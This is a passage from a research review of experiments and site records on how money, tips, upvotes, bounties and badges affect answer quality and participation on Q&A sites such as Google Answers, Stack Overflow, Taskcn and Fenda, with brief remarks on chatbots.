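Harper and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites* (2008), reporting that paying more led to better answers. They wrote 126 questions and compared the answers from several free and paid sites. According to a University of Minnesota release, *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), the questions asked for facts, opinions and advice on subjects from barbecued spare ribs to the first woman to speak a line in a talking film. A panel of evaluators ranked Google Answers first when the price was $10 or more, and its answers at that price were long and detailed, with many links. At $3, Google Answers did no better than Yahoo Answers, which was free. Yahoo Answers beat both reference librarians and a site where a single volunteer expert replied.

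The price comparison within Google Answers is an experiment, because the researchers set the price. The comparison between sites is weaker evidence, because Yahoo Answers differed from a library desk in who could answer, how many did, what they earned and how the page looked, and the study can't show which difference mattered. Joseph Konstan, who co-wrote the study, credited the larger community, and a simple calculation supports him. If each reply has a 30% chance of being good, five independent replies give the asker an 83% chance of at least one good answer. Five replies from the same chatbot are not independent, so they would help much less.

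### Why the two experiments disagree

Chen and colleagues offered two explanations, both about how answers were rated. Harper's raters were undergraduates studying English, while their own had trained in reference work. Earlier studies had also found that ordinary users prefer long answers. On Yahoo Answers, length alone predicted the best answer about 62% of the time. If untrained raters take length as a sign of quality, and Researchers write more when paid more, then higher-priced answers will get higher ratings even if the extra paragraphs add nothing. Reward models trained on human votes also tend to score longer answers higher.

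The other explanation is that the raters read different material. Harper's raters judged the free comments along with the official answer, while Chen's left the comments out because nobody had paid the commenters. Including the comments suits an asker deciding how much to offer, who cares about the whole page, but an economist studying how payment changes the work of the person paid has to leave them out.

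The experiments also tested different prices, which may explain more than either point about the raters. Google's pricing advice, reprinted by Chen and colleagues, suggested $2 to $5 for a question that needed a single link or fact, $10 to $15 for about 30 minutes' work, and $20 to $50 for at least 30 minutes. At $100, a Researcher would typically spend two to four hours. Harper and colleagues compared $3 with $10, which fell in different bands. Chen and colleagues compared $20 with $30, which fell in the same band, so a Researcher who followed the advice had little reason to treat them differently. Both findings could be correct for the prices tested.

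Jeon, Kim and Chen (2010), two of whom had worked on the first experiment, reanalyzed the data from both experiments in *Re-examining price as a predictor of answer quality*. They separated the chance that a question gets an official answer from the quality of that answer, which an average score combines. A higher price raised the chance of an official answer but had no significant effect on the quality of the answers given.

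The counts from the $20 and $30 offers show how this could produce the disagreement. Suppose raters give a page 4 if it has an official answer and 1 if it has only stray comments. With 17 answers, the 25 questions at $20 average 3.04. With 23, the questions at $30 average 3.76. Someone rating whole pages would conclude that money buys quality, although no official answer is better than any other. (With so few questions, the gap between 17 and 23 could itself be chance.)

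Random assignment makes it valid to compare all 25 questions at one price with all 25 at the other, but not to compare only the answered ones. Questions that get an answer at $30 but would not at $20 are probably harder, and harder questions tend to get worse answers. They pull down the average quality at $30 and could hide a real improvement on the rest.

Site records alone would also have understated how much higher prices attract answers. In the 10,317 questions that Chen and colleagues downloaded, Researchers answered 38% of those priced at $5 or less and 39% of those between $25 and $100. The share reached 46% only above $100. Askers pay more for harder questions, which probably offset most of the effect of the higher price.

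AI models answer almost any question for free, so there is little room left for the effect that Jeon and colleagues found, in which offering more money brought more answers. An asker who offers money now is paying for a better answer than the free one, and the two experiments' evidence is weakest on whether paying more improves answers.

### More pay, more output

Google chose the Researchers on Google Answers, and they had public track records to protect. On Mechanical Turk, almost anyone can sign up, tasks last minutes, and experimenters can hire a thousand people for the price of a few dozen Google Answers questions. Mason and Watts ran the best-known experiments on pay there in 2009. In one task, workers put traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart back in order. Watts told The Pennsylvania Gazette, in *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, that this is hard when traffic is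 slow. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate.

Mason and Watts explained this by anchoring, the tendency to judge a figure by the first one seen. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) recounts that workers surveyed afterwards always valued the task at more than they had been paid, and that those paid more valued it more highly. Workers on the highest rate felt about as underpaid as those on the lowest, and so had no more reason to take care.

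Yin and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, that a worker paid a fixed amount per task earns more by doing each one just well enough and moving on. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Mason and Watts found that a quota, which pays only for a completed set of tasks, produced better work for less money than a piece rate, which pays for each item. Yahoo's two points for any answer were a piece rate, as is any scheme that pays for each reply posted.

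*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that simply raising pay can improve quality. The researchers paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, workers were randomly assigned to receive no bonus, an unconditional extra $1, or an extra $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Because workers learned of the bonus only after accepting, the higher pay could not have attracted better workers. The Google Answers experiments could not rule out this selection effect.

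Workers guaranteed a $1 bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without a bonus. Making the bonus conditional on performance produced the same gain at lower cost, since only some workers earned it. Half the workers were told that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base pay. In the groups without a conditional bonus, these workers found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others. This suggests why the unconditional bonus worked. Mechanical Turk requesters can refuse to pay for bad work, so workers seem to treat every payment as partly conditional, and a larger payment gives them more to lose.

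Ho and colleagues then tried four kinds of task and found that bonuses improved quality only on what they call effort-responsive tasks, where people who spent longer also did better. This explains why some earlier studies found no effect. Either the work was so easy that people did it well at any rate of pay, or the instructions had already spelled out what was good enough.

Yin and colleagues' own experiments seem at first to contradict this. Workers clicked on a moving button or looked for five differences between two pictures, and were offered a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of a base pay of 1 cent per task. The size of the bonus did not affect quality or time spent. But Ho and colleagues point out that every group was offered a bonus, and that even the smallest was four times the base pay and may already have been enough to get full effort.

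Changing the bonus did affect scores. When it fell from 32 cents on the first pair of pictures to 4 cents on the second, workers' scores dropped by 0.76 of a difference more than those of workers who stayed at 32 cents. When it rose from 4 cents to 32, scores increased by 0.30 relative to those of workers who stayed at 4. An operator who raises rewards to attract answerers and later cuts them might therefore get less careful work than if the rewards had started low, though Yin and colleagues observed each worker for only two tasks of a few minutes.

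All these tasks have a right answer that a computer can check, as *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out about those of Mason and Watts, but most questions on a site like Yahoo Answers don't. Ho and colleagues attribute the effect of extra pay to the threat that bad work will be rejected. An employer who cannot tell good work from bad cannot make that threat. The refund rule on Google Answers created such a threat, and Chen and colleagues chose questions on which effort should help, so their null result is more surprising than it would be elsewhere. The reason may be the narrow gap between their two prices or the small number of answers.

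### One anonymous upvote

Nobody pays for answers on Stack Overflow, so the nearest thing to a tip is an upvote. *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2024) measured the effect of a single upvote. Jiang opened several accounts and answered programming questions until the accounts had earned the right to vote. Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang cast one anonymous upvote for each of 6,024 users, chosen at random from a sample of 12,182. Each vote went to an answer posted three days earlier with a score of zero or higher. The median user had written only four answers and had 51 reputation points, so the 10 points from an upvote were a noticeable gain.

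Within 21 days, 26.1% of users without the extra vote had written another answer. The extra vote raised that share by 4.2 percentage points. The gap was the same size after 120 days, so the vote did not just bring forward answers that people would have written anyway. Most of the gain came from people who wrote one answer instead of none. The effect was largest, at 6.3 points, for users with five to ten earlier answers, and smaller for those with more than ten, who presumably knew better how readers receive their work.

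Jiang also tested whether people were answering to earn the site's privileges. The vote carried users who were less than about 10 points short of the next privilege past it, so their next target was further away. If privileges were their main motive, they should have eased off. Instead, the vote raised their chance of answering by 4 percentage points, about as much as it did for everyone else. Jiang estimates, using a model fitted to these data, that the share of people who answer would fall to 26% of its normal level without the social rewards of reputation, but only to 84% without privileges. The finding that social rewards matter more is more believable than the exact figures, because the model's estimate of how much people value privileges has a wide margin of error.

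The later answers were similar to the comparison group's in length, amount of code, votes and acceptances. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between answered questions at Google Answers, because it covers only the 3,327 people who wrote again, and the vote influenced who they were. No expert raters checked the answers. The experiment also can't predict what would happen if Stack Overflow gave everyone an extra vote, since a vote that everyone gets is no sign that an answer was useful. Jiang's votes went to any answer that readers had not marked down, so someone who pasted in a chatbot's reply could have received the same encouragement as someone who worked the problem out.

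## Transaction records of sites that paid for answers

The two main experiments at Google Answers used about a hundred questions each, but the site also left a public record of every question, price, answer and tip, which researchers could download in bulk. Others collected similar records from Mahalo, Fenda, the Chinese contest site Taskcn and the Korean text-message service Jisiklog. These records cover many thousands of people spending their own money and time, but nobody set the prices at random, so selection effects may explain many of the patterns.

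### Price and the number of answers

*Social Preferences?* (Regner, 2009) covers all 146,656 questions ever posted on Google Answers. Researchers answered 57,833 of them, or 39%. The average price was $22.84 for answered questions and $20.19 for unanswered ones, a small gap that is consistent with higher prices going to questions few people could answer. The share answered fell from 53% in 2003 to 28% in 2006, even though askers were offering more by then. Regner also cites an earlier study by Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid, who found that questions with comments were more likely to get an official answer. Comments may have drawn Researchers' attention, or interesting questions may have attracted both comments and answers.

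Mahalo allowed several answers to each question, so researchers can use its records to test whether money brought in more of them. Hsieh and colleagues gathered 22,205 questions posted between December 2008 and May 2009 and picked 800 at random, half of them paid for by the asker. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how factual, urgent and difficult each question was. Paid questions averaged 4.2 answers and free ones 2.2, but Mahalo displayed paid questions higher on its home page, so Hsieh and colleagues compared the 400 paid questions only with one another.

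| Reward | Questions | Answers, relative to $1 questions | Answers from highly rated answerers, relative to $1 questions | Archival value (standard deviations from the average rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 235 | 1 | 1 | −0.04 |
| $2 to $3 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Over $3 | 61 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 0.16 |

Askers who paid at least $3 more than the minimum got about one extra answer. Rewards of $2 or more also brought longer answers than $1 did (the average rose by 0.22 to 0.25 on a logarithmic scale), with no significant further gain above $3. Askers were 8 to 13 percentage points more likely to rate the best answer "good" or higher at the higher prices, but this difference was within the margin of error. The study had only 61 questions above $3, so it could have missed a real improvement.

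Asker ratings were also a weak measure of quality. Hsieh and colleagues point out that many askers left no rating, and that some may have given high ratings to answerers they hoped to meet again. Askers who had paid more may have convinced themselves that the answer was good, or expected more of it.

Question difficulty probably hides part of the effect of price. Harder questions got fewer answers and lower ratings, and askers paid more for them. Hsieh and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as judged by workers who had read only the question. Any difficulty those workers missed would make higher prices look less effective than they were.

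### Contests on Taskcn

Yang, Adamic and Ackerman, in *Crowdsourcing and Knowledge Sharing*, studied 3,112 tasks completed between June 2006 and December 2007 on Taskcn, a witkey site where every entrant submits finished work. The average task had 184 competitors. Of the 185,429 people who entered at least one contest, only 3.2% ever won.

*Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) gives a misleading account of earlier research on Taskcn, reporting that it found a low correlation between the reward and the number of submissions. The original study found a correlation of 0.43 once both figures were on a logarithmic scale, which suits data with a few very large values. A footnote in that study explains that a previous paper, Yang, Adamic and Ackerman's *Competing to Share Expertise*, missed the link because it did not use logarithms.

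The reward correlated more strongly with how many people viewed a task (0.64) or registered for it (0.60) than with how many submitted something. Two professional designers rated 157 design tasks without knowing the rewards, and the tasks they thought needed more skill tended to pay more. Some people may have signed up for the money and then found the work too hard.

In June 2009, Liu and colleagues posted 148 translation and programming tasks of similar difficulty on Taskcn and randomly set each reward at 100 or 300 yuan, about $15 or $44. The higher reward drew significantly more submissions and better ones, as judged by raters who did not know what the study was testing. On Google Answers, where one Researcher at a time took a question, a higher price did not detectably improve the official answer. A higher reward works in a contest partly by attracting better entrants, since experienced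 Taskcn users were more likely than newcomers to choose the well-paid tasks.

For some translation tasks, the researchers posted a good translation of their own early in the contest, where other contestants could read it. Experienced users were then less likely to enter, and the average quality of the other submissions fell. If people respond the same way to a good chatbot answer, a site that posts one under every new question could lose its strongest human answerers first.

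Taskcn also had a filler problem long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that the median translation task on the site drew 42 submissions and the median programming task six, possibly because anyone could submit the output of a translation program. In their own experiment, they had three bilingual students identify the machine translations. The average translation task offered 137 yuan, of which the winner received 80%, and drew 109 submissions. An average submission earned about one yuan, or 15 US cents, which is very little for translating a document by hand but enough to make pasting it into a program worthwhile.

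### What a price reveals about a question

Hsieh and colleagues found that Mahalo askers seemed to decide separately whether to pay and how much. To study the first decision, they used 333 questions from before Mahalo began to fund rewards itself. A question that the workers rated one standard deviation more factual than average had about five times the odds of being paid. Difficulty made no significant difference to whether people paid, but it was the only question characteristic that predicted how much they offered. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that people think it normal to buy information but odd to pay someone for a conversation.

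Questions with higher rewards also had higher archival value. The gain came between $1 and $2, with no significant difference between the middle and top prices, so Hsieh and colleagues recommend using price as a threshold for filtering an archive. The selection effect is useful here because someone searching the archive can infer from the price that the asker thought the question was worth $2, even if the price improved nothing.

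A company choosing text to train an AI model could use prices in the same way. A price posted in advance cannot reward an answer for sounding convincing, as a vote can. But the gain in archival value was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a price does not show whether the answers are correct. Prices would also stop being informative if the site itself paid the reward, as Mahalo did for free questions.

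### Who tips, and how Researchers respond

Google Answers introduced tips in October 2002, six months after it opened. Regner found that askers tipped 24% of answers from then on, with a median tip of $5. Of the 21,512 people who asked a single question and never returned, 15% left a tip, although they had no reputation to build. These askers were more likely to tip when the answer was long for its price, which Regner attributes to reciprocity, the wish to return a kindness.

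Some of these one-time askers may have planned to come back until a poor answer discouraged them. To check this, Regner compared the answers they received with the first answers that returning askers received, and found about 51 words per dollar in both groups.

The tipping rate rose from 23% among people who posted two questions to 35% among those who posted ten or more. Regner suggests that about 15% of askers tip out of reciprocity, and that another 20% do so to get better answers in future. But Regner's figures also imply that returning askers tipped about a quarter of the time on their first question, which was more often than one-time askers did. Part of the gap between frequent and infrequent askers is therefore a selection effect, unless returning askers tipped on their first question because they already planned to ask again.

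Google announced on 28 November 2006 that the site would soon stop accepting questions. The closure made it possible to test whether askers had been tipping strategically, because a tip could no longer buy better service. Among the questions answered within ten days during this final period, 26 were the last that a repeat asker ever posted. Eight of those askers (31%) tipped, which is close to the usual rate for frequent askers. This suggests that many frequent askers were not tipping strategically, although the sample is small.

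Researchers wrote more words per dollar for askers who had tipped often, though only once those askers had posted several questions. Regner concludes that Researchers looked up an asker's record and adjusted their effort. He describes typing an asker's ID into a search box, whereas *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers* states that the site's search function did not make it easy to find questions by asker. The pattern could also arise without any lookups, because some people tend to ask questions that need long answers and would tip for those answers repeatedly.

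Regner's claim that effort rose after Google introduced tips is weaker. The average answer grew from 480 words to 620, but prices rose faster, so words per dollar fell from 56 to 52. The increase in effort appears only after Regner adjusts for a yearly decline in words per dollar. That adjustment assumes the decline was unrelated to effort.

### Who keeps answering

In *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, Edelman studied the site's first 20 months, when 534 Researchers answered 24,290 of 43,262 questions, or 56%. The busiest gave 960 answers and earned about $17,500. To estimate hourly pay, Edelman treated the time between question and answer as working time and left out questions that had waited a long time. By this measure, a Researcher with no experience earned about $7.61 an hour, and each further answer added about two cents an hour. Regner calculated a similar measure but decided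 not to rely on it, because a question might have waited unread before anyone started work. Edelman acknowledges that such waiting would make the estimate too low.

Edelman found that Researchers received higher ratings and larger tips as they gained experience. This could mean that they learned on the job, or that the better ones stayed. To find out which, Edelman looked only at each person's first ten answers. Those who went on to answer more questions had not started with significantly better ratings, which favours the first explanation.

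The ratings in this study may be unreliable. Edelman lists ratings for all but 65 of the 24,290 answers, and most of those ratings are 4.5 stars. Regner found ratings on only 63% of answers after October 2002, and the most common was 5 stars. Edelman's software may have recorded each Researcher's average score instead of the score for the individual answer. If so, the ratings could not show whether a Researcher improved. The evidence from tips would still stand, but the effect is tiny. Tips rose by about 2.5 cents per answer for every ten questions of experience.

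Specialists earned better ratings and larger tips but less per hour, probably because they passed up well-paid questions in other fields. Edelman suggested that Google could improve quality by making Researchers stay within their subjects. This depends on specializing having made people better at answering. If the people who chose to specialize were already experts, forcing the others to do so would lower their pay without improving their answers.

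Raban (2008), in *The incentive structure in an online information market*, used about 52,000 answers by 523 Researchers to study what kept them working. The prospect of a tip was the best predictor of participation for both occasional and frequent Researchers. For occasional Researchers, the next best predictors were the price and then comments from other users. For frequent ones, they were comments and ratings. Raban concludes that money draws people in and social contact keeps them there, so the two support each other and payment does not crowd out other motives.

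The records fit this account but can't establish it, because sociable people may simply have stayed longer. Everyone in the data had also applied to answer questions for money, so the study could not observe anyone whom payment had deterred. Raban's finding is a reason for an AI service that pays experts to write or check answers to let them talk to users and to one another, though these experts might respond differently from the people Raban studied.

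On Taskcn, Yang and colleagues found that people who won their first contest made an average of 4.4 submissions in total, compared with 3.2 for those who lost. But skilled people are more likely to win, and they may have more reason to stay whether or not they win their first contest. Jiang's experiment on Stack Overflow gives better evidence that early success encourages people to continue, because it assigned upvotes at random.

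Most people who kept entering contests on Taskcn didn't win more often over time, even though they learned to choose less crowded ones. The exception was a group of 231 people with at least five wins each, who won about a fifth of all the prizes and chose less crowded contests from the start. An operator who looked only at this group would conclude that persistence leads to more wins, although about a third of all participants had entered three times or fewer and then stopped.

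### Experts who set their own prices

For *Analyzing Payment-Driven Targeted Q&A Systems* (2018), Jan, Wang and colleagues collected 212,082 answers posted on Fenda between May and July 2016. They also collected 9,199 from Whale, a similar American app with video answers, where most people charged nothing.

Fenda's 4,370 verified experts gave 81% of the answers in the data and brought in 95% of the money. But the researchers started from the list of experts and worked outwards, so they missed many ordinary users. Of the totals that Fenda announced, the experts accounted for at least 24% of answers and 45% of revenue, though they were a small share of users. The top earner, the businessman Wang Sicong, made $33,130 from 31 answers about gossip and investment. He charged $500 per answer, and an average of 9,484 people paid to listen to each one.

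Experts on Fenda gave about one answer every two days, while the average Stack Overflow user gave one every hundred days. Payment may explain some of the gap, but so may Fenda's choice of experts and the excitement of its first months. The average wait for an answer was 10.4 hours. Questions with higher fees were not answered faster, and experts were slower than ordinary users. The data exclude unanswered questions, so they can't be used to measure how often an expert ignored a request and the asker got a refund.

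Jan and colleagues also followed 2,094 people who had given at least ten answers. About a third raised and lowered their fees often, and many of them later answered more questions and earned more. Those who kept their fees steady or only raised them tended to answer less and lose income. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation. Celebrities probably faced a rush of questions when they joined, and demand might then have fallen whatever they charged.

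Askers received half of each listening fee, which gave them a reason to ask questions that others would pay to hear answered. About 40% of questions made a profit for the asker, although the average asker lost $1.95 overall. The fee also attracted what Jan and colleagues call bounty hunters, 111 users (0.13% of askers) who posted 11% of the questions. They chose experts who charged about 80 cents and drew 15.5 listeners per answer. Each listener was worth 6.3 cents to the asker after Fenda's commission, so an average question brought in 98 cents and made a profit of 18 cents. By the same calculation, a question to one of the other experts, who charged $2.49 and drew 23 listeners, lost about $1.04 on average. One bounty hunter asked more than 1,300 questions in two months and made $194, or about 15 cents per question. Dealing with all these questions left the experts less time for other askers.

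Some pairs of users appeared to work together. One person answered 435 questions, 309 of them from a single asker who never asked anyone else. Those 309 questions cost 16 cents each, less than the answerer's usual fee. The answerer earned $690 in total, and the asker earned $244 from listeners. Jan and colleagues suspect that such pairs wanted to make the answerer look popular. When partners pay each other, they lose only Fenda's 10% commission, or 1.6 cents on a 16-cent question. Each listener earns the pair 12.6 cents, enough to cover the commission on nearly eight staged questions.

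Whale had no comparable bounty hunters, probably because they would have earned almost nothing. It gave listeners free coins every day, and askers received nothing when listeners spent those coins. The researchers noted that neither bounty hunting nor collusion broke the rules, and that the people involved worked hard to think up interesting questions. On a site like Fenda today, a chatbot could write the questions and answers, and a synthetic voice could read them out. The commission would then be almost the only cost of staging a question.

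### Cents per answer, with paid checking

ChaCha and Jisiklog answered questions sent by text message and paid their workers a fixed fee per answer. ChaCha, an American service, paid 10 to 20 cents for an answer and one cent for checking someone else's. Jisiklog charged the asker 200 won, about 20 US cents, and paid 80 won to the person who answered and 20 won to the person who checked. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2013) describe Jisiklog's fees in *Analyzing Crowd Workers in Mobile Pay-for-Answer Q&A*. They collected 18.9 million Jisiklog questions and answers from 2007 to 2012 and surveyed 245 workers.

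A Jisiklog worker had three minutes, or four on request, to search the web and write an answer of at most 150 bytes, citing the page it came from. The average answer took 89 seconds. At that speed, a worker who never waited for a question would have earned about 3,250 won ($3.25) an hour.

New workers' answers went to an expert for approval before the asker saw them. Anyone could become an expert by reaching a certain level and then, within one week, giving at least ten answers with 90% approved and no objections. Experts' answers went straight to the asker, but experienced members could file an objection to any answer, and experts earned 5 won each for voting on it. The objector received 100 won from the answerer if the objection succeeded and paid the answerer 165 won if it failed.

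These amounts made objecting worthwhile only for someone at least 62% sure of winning. One worker reported filing more than 6,000 objections, mostly about out-of-date travel directions. The fine was a weak deterrent against careless answers, because an expert who kept the 80-won fee and risked losing 100 won would profit on average unless objectors caught more than 80% of the bad answers. Workers also lost points, which mattered to anyone who wanted a higher level, but almost none of those surveyed gave levels or rankings as a reason for working.

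About 70% of the workers surveyed said they worked at least partly for money, 30% for fun and 26% to learn. Experienced workers mentioned pocket money more often than novices did (77% against 57%). Lee and colleagues conclude that money did not crowd out other motives, since experienced workers mentioned those too. But workers discouraged by the pay may have left before the survey, which would also explain why experienced workers mentioned pocket money more often.

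Jisiklog's workers did much the same job as an answer engine, which searches the web and condenses what it finds into a short reply with a source. They earned four times as much for writing an answer as for checking one. AI makes the writing almost free, but a human checker would still have to open the source and compare it with the reply, so a service that kept human checkers would spend most of its labour budget on them.

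## Activity records of sites that used points, badges and bounties

The sites that never paid anyone left much larger records than those that did, but these are harder to use for measuring the effect of a reward. Yahoo Answers gave the same ten points for every best answer, so researchers can't compare high rewards with low ones there. They have instead studied which answers won, when they arrived and who wrote them. Stack Overflow's bounties are more like payments, because the person who posts one decides how many of their own points to offer.

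### What won the points on Yahoo Answers

Adamic, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers*, analysed one month of activity on the site, comprising 8.5 million answers to 1.2 million questions. Much of it was conversation. People posted 216,061 questions about dating and 129,013 about religion, but only 48,624 about mathematics. A question about whether Angelina Jolie or Jennifer Aniston was the better actress got 33 answers one time and 50 another, while the average chemistry question got two. Giving an opinion about an actress takes less work than solving a chemistry problem but could earn the same reward. Of 100 random Programming questions that the researchers rated, only one needed more expertise than a student has after a year. An AI model trained on this archive would learn from a lot of talk about popular subjects and little advanced knowledge.

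To find out what askers rewarded, Adamic and colleagues tried to predict which answers had been chosen as best, using a sample in which half had been, so guessing would be right half the time. Answer length alone gave the right prediction about 62% of the time. Adding the number of competing answers and the writer's record raised accuracy to 73% for Programming and 69% for both Marriage & Divorce and Wrestling. The writer's earlier best answers in the same category were more predictive in Programming than in the other two. Best answers in other categories did not improve the predictions, which is a reason to distrust a single site-wide total such as Yahoo's levels.

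*Predictors of high-quality answers*, a study of 1,600 pairs of questions and answers from the same site, found only a weak association between length and quality. Completeness, accuracy and reliability were much better predictors of quality. Askers may therefore favor longer answers more than their quality justifies, though the two studies drew different samples and measured different things.

Askers also rewarded agreement. Adamic and colleagues cite an earlier study of the comments askers left when they picked a winning answer, which attributed 17% of the choices to accuracy, detail and similar qualities, and 33% to agreement, emotional support and the like. This is an early sign of why people might prefer a sycophantic AI answer. But when Adamic and colleagues read the answers to 300 questions about programming, cancer and celebrities, they mostly agreed with the asker's choice. When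 they disagreed, the asker's choice could still be their second or third. An asker's pick was therefore a fair guide to quality when there were several good replies.

The share of a person's answers chosen as best is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many others replied. Baby Names questions drew 24 answers on average, so a typical answerer would win about 4% of the time there and about half the time in chemistry. This may be why, among the 41,266 users who posted at least 40 answers that month, specialists did no better overall than people who answered on many topics. Specialists did better within technical categories. The correlation between spreading answers widely and winning was −0.22 in Computers & Internet and −0.01 in Sports.

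*10 points for the best answer!* (2013) gathered 12,939 Yahoo questions in which the asker explicitly offered points. Yahoo gave the ten points anyway, so the offer did not increase the reward. Answerers may still have taken it as a sign that the asker intended to come back and choose a winner.

### Early and late answers

In Naver records, the last answer won more often than the one before it. This fits Jain and colleagues' model, in which people gain by waiting to build on earlier replies, but the same pattern could appear on a site where nobody waits.

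If an asker closes a question as soon as a good answer arrives, that answer is the last one. When a question gets only one answer, the winning answer is also the last. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Knowledge iN Predicts Growth as an "Open Knowledge Community"* reports that Naver's archive held 350 million questions and 600 million answers by November 2024, or about 1.7 answers per question. Suppose that of ten questions, six have one answer, two have two, one has three and one has four, which also averages 1.7. Askers who chose at random would pick the last answer 76% of the time. If Jain and colleagues are right that askers could choose several best answers, the last answer had more chances to be chosen.

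A better test would look only at questions with several answers and at people who were online when the question appeared. Regulars who saw the question, held back and then posted an answer that used the earlier ones were waiting for others to answer first. Nam, Ackerman and Adamic (2009) collected 2.6 million question-and-answer pairs from Naver, interviewed 26 users and found that even the top answerers took part only intermittently. Points were part of their motive, but people who visit intermittently have little opportunity to time their answers.

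Timing also matters on Stack Overflow. Using the site's full public records, *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014) found that an answer's timing predicted acceptance as strongly as the features of the text that people associate with quality. But the incentive to wait is weaker there. Acceptance does not close a question, and every later visitor can upvote, so an answer posted in the first hour has longer to earn points than one posted on the third day. The resulting archive has many answers that could be written quickly. Under these rules, chatbot answers have an advantage unrelated to their accuracy, because a chatbot can always answer first.

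### Bounties on Stack Overflow

When nobody has solved a Stack Overflow question within two days, it gets hardly any new answers, comments or edits. Bounties address this problem. In *Bounties on Technical Q&A Sites*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues examined 129,202 questions that had bounties between September 2011 and August 2017. A bounty puts the question on a "featured" list for up to seven days, with a label showing how many points are on offer. The person who posts the bounty never gets the points back, even if no answer comes, so unlike a Mahalo asker, they gain nothing by rejecting a good answer.

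Bounty questions had a solved rate of 65.5%, compared with 48.9% for 12.4 million questions without a bounty. However, a bounty question counted as solved if someone received the bounty, whereas any other question counted as solved if the asker accepted an answer. The 65.5% matches the share of all 129,202 bounty questions whose bounty did not expire, so it appears to include 3,894 bounties that users posted to thank the writer of an existing answer. Without those, the rate would be about 64%. It also appears to include bounties that the site awarded automatically because the person who posted them did not choose a recipient. Under the rules for automatic awards, a new answer with at least two votes can receive half the points whether or not it solves the problem.

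The comparison is also unfair to bounties because nobody can post one until a question is two days old, when the easy questions have mostly been solved. All those easy questions count in the group without bounties. The gap is much wider among questions still unsolved after 100 days. Of these, 55% of those with a bounty were later solved (2,605 of 4,776), compared with 1.7% of those without (104,831 of 6.3 million).

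This second comparison is biased in the other direction. Only the asker can accept an answer, and many askers have left the site after 100 days, so their questions count as unsolved even if a perfect answer arrives. A bounty question always has at least one interested person, the one who has just given up points for it. If only one asker in twenty were still active, the 1.7% would mean that about a third of the questions with active askers were solved. The actual proportion is unknown, but the bounty's own effect is probably much smaller than the gap between 1.7% and 55%.

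| Age of the question when the bounty appeared | Share of bounties | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Third day, the earliest possible | 25% | 71% |
| 4 to 7 days | 44% | 65% |
| 8 to 30 days | 15% | 62% |
| 31 to 100 days | 6% | 59% |
| 101 to 365 days | 6% | 55% |
| Over a year | 4% | 54% |

Zhou and colleagues advise users to post a bounty as soon as the rules allow. The table supports this advice only if questions with early and late bounties are equally hard, but a question that no one has managed to answer in a year is probably harder than a new one.

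Questions with bounties received more answers, comments and edits in the following week than other questions of the same age with the same subject tags, and activity on most of them rose after the bounty appeared. A bounty also puts the question on the featured list, so people might have come for the points or because they saw the question there.

Bounty size helps a little in separating the effect of points from that of visibility, because a 50-point question gets on the same list as a 500-point one. The solved rate rose from 62.9% at 50 points to 88.1% at 500, and size remained one of the strongest predictors after the researchers adjusted for other features of the question, the people and the subject. This suggests that points matter as well as visibility. But larger bounties didn't bring faster solutions (the correlation between size and time was −0.02), which is unexpected if people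 were competing for the points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that large bounties may go to harder or less popular questions. People who stake 500 points may also write clearer questions. A site could separate the two effects by featuring some randomly chosen questions without points.

The number of answers a question already had predicted a solution even better than the size of the bounty did. In the researchers' model, the chance of a solution was 59% for questions with no earlier answer and at least 90% for those with more than three. Later answerers may have built on earlier attempts, as Jain and colleagues' model assumes. Questions with several attempts may also just be ones that many people understand.

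Bounties helped most in subjects with many potential answerers. For subjects with more than 100,000 answerers, the typical solved rate was 75% with a bounty and 57% without. For those with fewer than 1,000, it was 58% and 47%. A bounty seems to work mainly by finding someone who already knows the answer. If chatbots now handle most questions that many people could answer, the remaining questions will tend to be the kind where bounties have helped least.

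The bounties that thanked somebody for an existing answer were similar to tips. The median person who posted one had 4,570 reputation points, compared with 706 for other bounties, and 55% had not asked the question. These bounties went to answers that had already done well, with a median score of 8 compared with 1 for a typical answer. Unlike a Google Answers tip, they often came from a reader who had found the answer useful and could judge whether it had worked, which an asker who tips on receiving an answer may not know yet.

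### Badges and the edits people make to win them

Users earn points with each action but receive a badge all at once. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models how this changes behaviour. In the model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, such as answering, voting and doing something other than visiting the site. Users dislike departing from that mix, but will do so if it brings a valuable badge close enough.

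A badge is worth more to users as they get closer to earning it, because they are less likely to lose interest first. Suppose a badge for casting 300 votes is worth $10 to someone who has a 5% chance each week of permanently losing interest in the site. Fifty weeks from the target, the user has about an 8% chance of reaching it, so the badge is worth 77 cents. Five weeks away, it is worth $7.74. The user therefore votes more and more as the target approaches, then returns to their old mix of activities. *Modeling the Successes and Failures of Content-Based Platforms* (Dev, 2021) describes the same rise in its summary of the research. Anderson and colleagues plotted activity relative to the day users won a badge and found that it rose before that day and fell afterwards.

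A plot like that would show some of this rise even if badges had no effect. People are more likely to reach 300 votes in a week when they happen to be voting a lot, so lining users up by the day they reached 300 will produce a peak there. Comparing them with users who pass 250 votes, where there is no badge, would show how much of the peak the badge caused. Jiang's experiment on Stack Overflow is another reason for caution, since users who had just passed a threshold for a privilege did not answer less. But privileges and badges may work differently, because a privilege is useful after the user has won it.

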